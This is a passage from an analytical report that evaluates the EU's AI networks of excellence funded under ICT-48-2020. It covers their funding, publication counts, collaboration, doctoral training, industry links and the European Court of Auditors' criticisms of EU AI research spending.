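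Funding per partner varied widely around the average. CTU's share of ELISE was €1.1 million, almost three times the average for the 30 organisations in that network and enough for a small research team. In VISION, CTU received €261,250 and Fondazione Bruno Kessler €176,250.

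## What did the networks achieve, and did they reduce fragmentation?

The four networks published a lot of research, founded a doctoral academy together and agreed on a joint research agenda in their final year. It is harder to say whether they made European AI research less fragmented. Most of the figures are counts of activities, such as papers and events, and come from the projects or from the Commission, which funded them.

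### Research

The networks funded under ICT-48-2020 produced "close to 4 000" publications, according to the European Commission's *Networks of Excellence*. The Commission calls them high-quality but does not explain how it judged their quality.

The €48 million in research grants comes to €12,000 for each of the 4,000 publications, which would pay for less than two months of a researcher's time at €80,000 a year. Most of the papers therefore almost certainly relied on other funding too, such as university salaries or national grants. That is normal in academic research, but it means the networks may not have caused all 4,000 publications. They had recruited established groups, which would have published a good deal anyway.

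A publication count also does not measure the papers' importance or indicate whether groups from different institutions wrote them together. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* gives more informative figures for TAILOR's first 18 months. The consortium had produced more than 100 articles, of which more than 50 were "A-level", presumably meaning they appeared in highly ranked journals or conferences. More than 14, or roughly one in seven, involved two or more partners.

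One in seven seems low for a project meant to connect research groups, but the pandemic prevented travel during those 18 months, so the partners had to rely on digital tools. Some of the articles were probably under way before the project started. A better test would compare the same groups' share of joint papers before 2020 with their share at the end of the project.

The Commission also lists practical results, including a deepfake detection service for events such as the war in Ukraine, an algorithm that improves breast cancer prognosis and a chatbot for migrants. It presents these as success stories but does not say how many people used them.

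### Collaboration

Much of the early contact took place online. HumanE-AI-Net's events attracted well over 1,000 participants worldwide in its first 18 months, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. They included a panel on AI regulation with a member of the European Parliament and a round table on AI and society with the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Sandy Pentland. Such events help researchers meet, but the network's microprojects were closer to the call's aims because researchers had to produce something together.

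The networks also cooperated to some extent. TAILOR, HumanE-AI-Net, VISION and CLAIRE organised three "theme development workshops", on AI in the public sector, future mobility and healthcare. Each brought AI researchers together with people from the sector to identify problems that needed research. CORDIS reports that TAILOR used the results, along with contributions from its own scientific teams, in its research roadmap.

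VISION, the support action, changed its priorities after a review at month 36, in August 2023. In its extra fourth year, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, VISION concentrated on:

- a common brand and visual identity for the networks
- an interactive map of AI research groups and companies
- a joint strategic research agenda
- regular meetings, including quarterly ones for the project coordinators and monthly ones for the project managers.

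The map could be the most useful of these for reducing duplication, since researchers cannot easily avoid repeating one another's work if they don't know who is doing what. To build it, VISION and the networks developed a shared classification of research topics and ran a survey. But in the final year VISION still called the map a "first prototype", and the map was not yet integrated with the AI-on-demand platform.

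*EU:s ambitioner i fråga om artificiell intelligens* (2024), the Swedish edition of a European Court of Auditors special report on the EU's AI ambitions, found that the EU had paid for three separate AI taxonomies without coordinating them. They came from VISION, the European Institute of Innovation and Technology, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The three may have served somewhat different purposes, but it is awkward that a project for reducing fragmentation became the auditors' example of poor coordination. The auditors blamed the lack of any EU body to coordinate AI projects rather than VISION itself.

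The joint research agenda was probably the clearest achievement in bringing the networks together. TAILOR and ELISE led the work, although they came from opposite sides of the disagreement between CLAIRE and ELLIS. The 2024 agenda sets out nine research challenges, including building the technical foundations of trustworthy AI and using AI and robotics to speed up research and innovation. The European Commission highlights one new priority, safe and reliable foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

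It is less clear how far the agenda influenced spending. The Commission says the agenda contributed significantly to the research funding roadmap of the AI, Data and Robotics Association (ADRA), which represents companies and research organisations in a partnership with the Commission. The Commission also suggests that national governments could use the agenda for their own funding programmes.

The European Court of Auditors found that the networks were the Commission's only means of encouraging coordination between national research agendas. The member states' expert group on AI had not discussed the research agenda between 2018 and 2022, apart from some initiatives on infrastructure. The networks could recommend priorities to governments but had no authority over national budgets. Their joint agenda appeared more than five years after the first Coordinated Plan.

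VISION's last report, covering September 2023 to August 2024, begins by stating that "the European AI community is fragmented". This is weak evidence that the networks had failed. The next sentence in CORDIS describes what VISION "aims" to do about the problem, so the consortium may have reused its original project description. The report does not measure fragmentation at either the start or the end of the project.

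The auditors found that 42% of Horizon 2020 grants for AI had recipients from at least three member states, compared with 28% for the whole programme. But research grants like those in ICT-48-2020 normally required partners from at least three countries, so taking part in one does not show that a group worked more closely with others than before. The networks clearly created new channels between research groups, but it is unknown how much duplicated work they prevented.

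### Training and attracting researchers

The four networks and VISION jointly founded the International AI Doctoral Academy (AIDA), which was supposed to coordinate the networks' doctoral and postdoctoral training and give students access to expertise from all of them. The European Commission credits the networks with a standardised AI PhD curriculum, research exchanges and summer schools.

HumanE-AI-Net's four-day advanced course on human-centred AI, held in 2021, is one of the better documented examples of training. It had 14 tutorials and four keynote talks, and 60 students attended in Berlin and 50 online. Project members gave more than half of the lectures. According to CORDIS, they planned to publish the content as a book and release the slides as a model for university courses.

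ELISE's public reports on CORDIS include four annual reports on how companies took part in its PhD and postdoctoral programme, and one on its joint activities with AIDA. The consortium therefore monitored company involvement, but the report titles do not give the number of students who worked with a company.

VISION's separate task of finding AI courses for non-ICT master's degrees is harder to trace. CORDIS's *Value and Impact through Synergy, Interaction and coOperation* lists two VISION reports on a European PhD curriculum, but no title or description in the list mentions master's degrees. VISION may have covered them in its wider work on training, which aimed to combine ethics, the humanities and technical subjects, but doctoral education appears to have received more attention.

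There is little evidence on whether Europe became more attractive to AI researchers. Summer schools and exchanges may have persuaded some people to stay, but showing this would require data on where PhD graduates went. The European Court of Auditors left AI talent and skills out of its audit because EU action in this area was more limited than national action.

### Companies and the AI-on-demand platform

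The networks supported companies partly through their own open calls. VISION prepared a guide for the networks with templates for announcing calls and evaluating proposals, so that each consortium did not have to invent its own procedure.

The European Commission mentions a collaborative platform for checking facts with publicly available information and early-warning systems for cyber risks as two results of this cooperation with industry. It also counts over 1,000 researchers and 100 industry organisations in the networks, but these totals include the later networks as well as the original four.

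The European Court of Auditors was more critical, pointing out that the private sector did not help to finance the networks or plan the calls for them. In the United States, companies had helped to finance the AI research institutes that federal agencies had been setting up since 2020. The networks lacked private money largely because the call covered all eligible costs.

The auditors also wrote that the EU's networks, unlike most of the American institutes, had not yet been given a sectoral specialisation. This criticism is fair for three of the four networks, but the auditors' own overview lists the fourth, AI4Media, as covering media and fake news.

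There are signs that the networks put results on the AI-on-demand platform, as the call required. According to CORDIS, HumanE-AI-Net published information and results from its microprojects there as "research bundles". ELISE reported on five use cases for the platform, and VISION planned and evaluated services to show users who was active in European AI.

It is uncertain how useful these contributions were. In its replies to the auditors, the European Commission (2024) said that the platform offered more than 193,510 "AI assets", but did not say how many came from the networks or how often anyone used them.

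The platform also had problems. At the time of the audit, the Commission had not yet chosen the consortium for the platform's next stage under the Digital Europe Programme, an EU programme for digital infrastructure and skills. Because the Commission had not assessed users' needs beforehand, it had to repeat the call for proposals and spend extra time finding out what users wanted. The networks had therefore been supplying the platform for several years before the Commission decided who would develop it further.

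### What the auditors found about EU spending on AI research

The Court of Auditors examined EU funding for AI research from 2014 to 2022 and adopted its report in April 2024. The networks ran until that August, so the auditors could not have assessed their final results. Most of the report's findings concern AI projects in general.

The European Court of Auditors found that the Commission had nearly met its spending target for 2018 to 2020, spending €1.4 billion of a planned €1.5 billion. In 2021 and 2022 it again spent €1.4 billion, but the target was €2 billion. The auditors attributed this shortfall mainly to the late adoption of Horizon Europe, the successor to Horizon 2020.

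These totals are estimates, because the auditors identified AI grants by searching project titles for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "deep learning". Such a search can easily miss relevant projects like ELISE, whose full title, "European Learning and Intelligent Systems Excellence", contains none of those three terms. The European Commission replied that its calls in 2021 and 2022 had mobilised over €3 billion for AI, but it counted the money in calls for proposals, whereas the auditors counted signed grants.

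The auditors were more worried about what happened to the results. The Commission had set no performance targets for its AI grants and did not monitor how they contributed to a European AI ecosystem. In Horizon 2020, it also did not collect such data after projects ended. Completed AI projects had produced 0.65 patent applications per €10 million of funding, compared with 0.87 for the programme as a whole.

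One project on cybersecurity for self-driving cars expanded its plan for using its results from about eight pages to 117, yet nothing reached the market. The auditors took this example and the patent figures from completed projects. The ICT-48 networks were still running, so neither is evidence against them.

The Commission accepted four of the auditors' eight recommendations, counting each part separately. It agreed to revise its investment targets, monitor its AI plan regularly, give small companies a single access point to AI facilities, and do more to support the use of research results. It rejected the other four, which Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024) described as an unusually high number.

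The Commission refused to introduce AI-specific performance targets, arguing that the technology was changing quickly and that the extra reporting would burden grant recipients. The reporting burden is a reasonable concern for small partners, but without a few common measures, the Commission will again have difficulty showing what its networks achieved.

The Commission also rejected national investment targets, partly because they might "lead to increased fragmentation", with several countries duplicating work in popular areas such as generative AI. It had also cited fragmentation to justify the networks. The auditors, by contrast, thought national targets would improve coordination.

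The member states mostly sided with the Commission in the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024). They warned that prescriptive national targets could cause duplication. They agreed in principle that measurable performance targets were necessary, but asked the Commission only to review its existing indicators and consider whether it needed special ones for AI. They also welcomed AI funding for a range of projects, from supercomputers to digital innovation hubs, but did not mention the networks of excellence.

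Later projects could be easier to assess. For Horizon Europe, which funds the later networks, the Commission promised to send grant recipients a questionnaire one to four years after their projects end, asking whether anyone has used the results. It made no such promise for Horizon 2020, which funded the original four.

### The later networks

The Commission continued to fund networks of excellence after 2020. The European Court of Auditors list four under Horizon Europe:

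| Network | Subject | Period | EU grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELSA | Secure and safe AI | 2022–2025 | €7.4 million |
| ELIAS | AI for sustainability | 2023–2027 | €11.0 million |
| ENFIELD | Trustworthy and green AI | 2023–2026 | €11.3 million |
| dAIEDGE | AI at the edge | 2023–2026 | €10.7 million |

These grants total €40.4 million. Adding the €50 million for ICT-48-2020 brings the total to about €90 million, slightly less than the "over EUR 100 million" that the European Commission reports for all its networks. The difference is probably due to a separate robotics network, which the Commission also describes as part of this effort.

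The robotics network and dAIEDGE cover two subjects that none of the first four networks specialised in, and ELSA made safety its main subject. But ELSA received the smallest grant in the table, about two-thirds of what the others got.

The robotics network encourages cooperation through what it calls "coopetition". Teams compete but share parts of their software through a common repository. A team earns credit for its own performance and for that of other teams that reuse its software. This gives researchers a direct reason to write software others can use, which a general obligation to upload results does not.

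According to the auditors' dates, ELSA ended in 2025, ENFIELD and dAIEDGE were due to finish in 2026, and only ELIAS would continue into 2027. The Commission may have extended some of them, as it did with the first networks. VISION wrote a report on how its activities could continue without its grant. Exchanges, meetings and an up-to-date map of the field need continued funding, but publications and teaching materials can remain useful without much of it.
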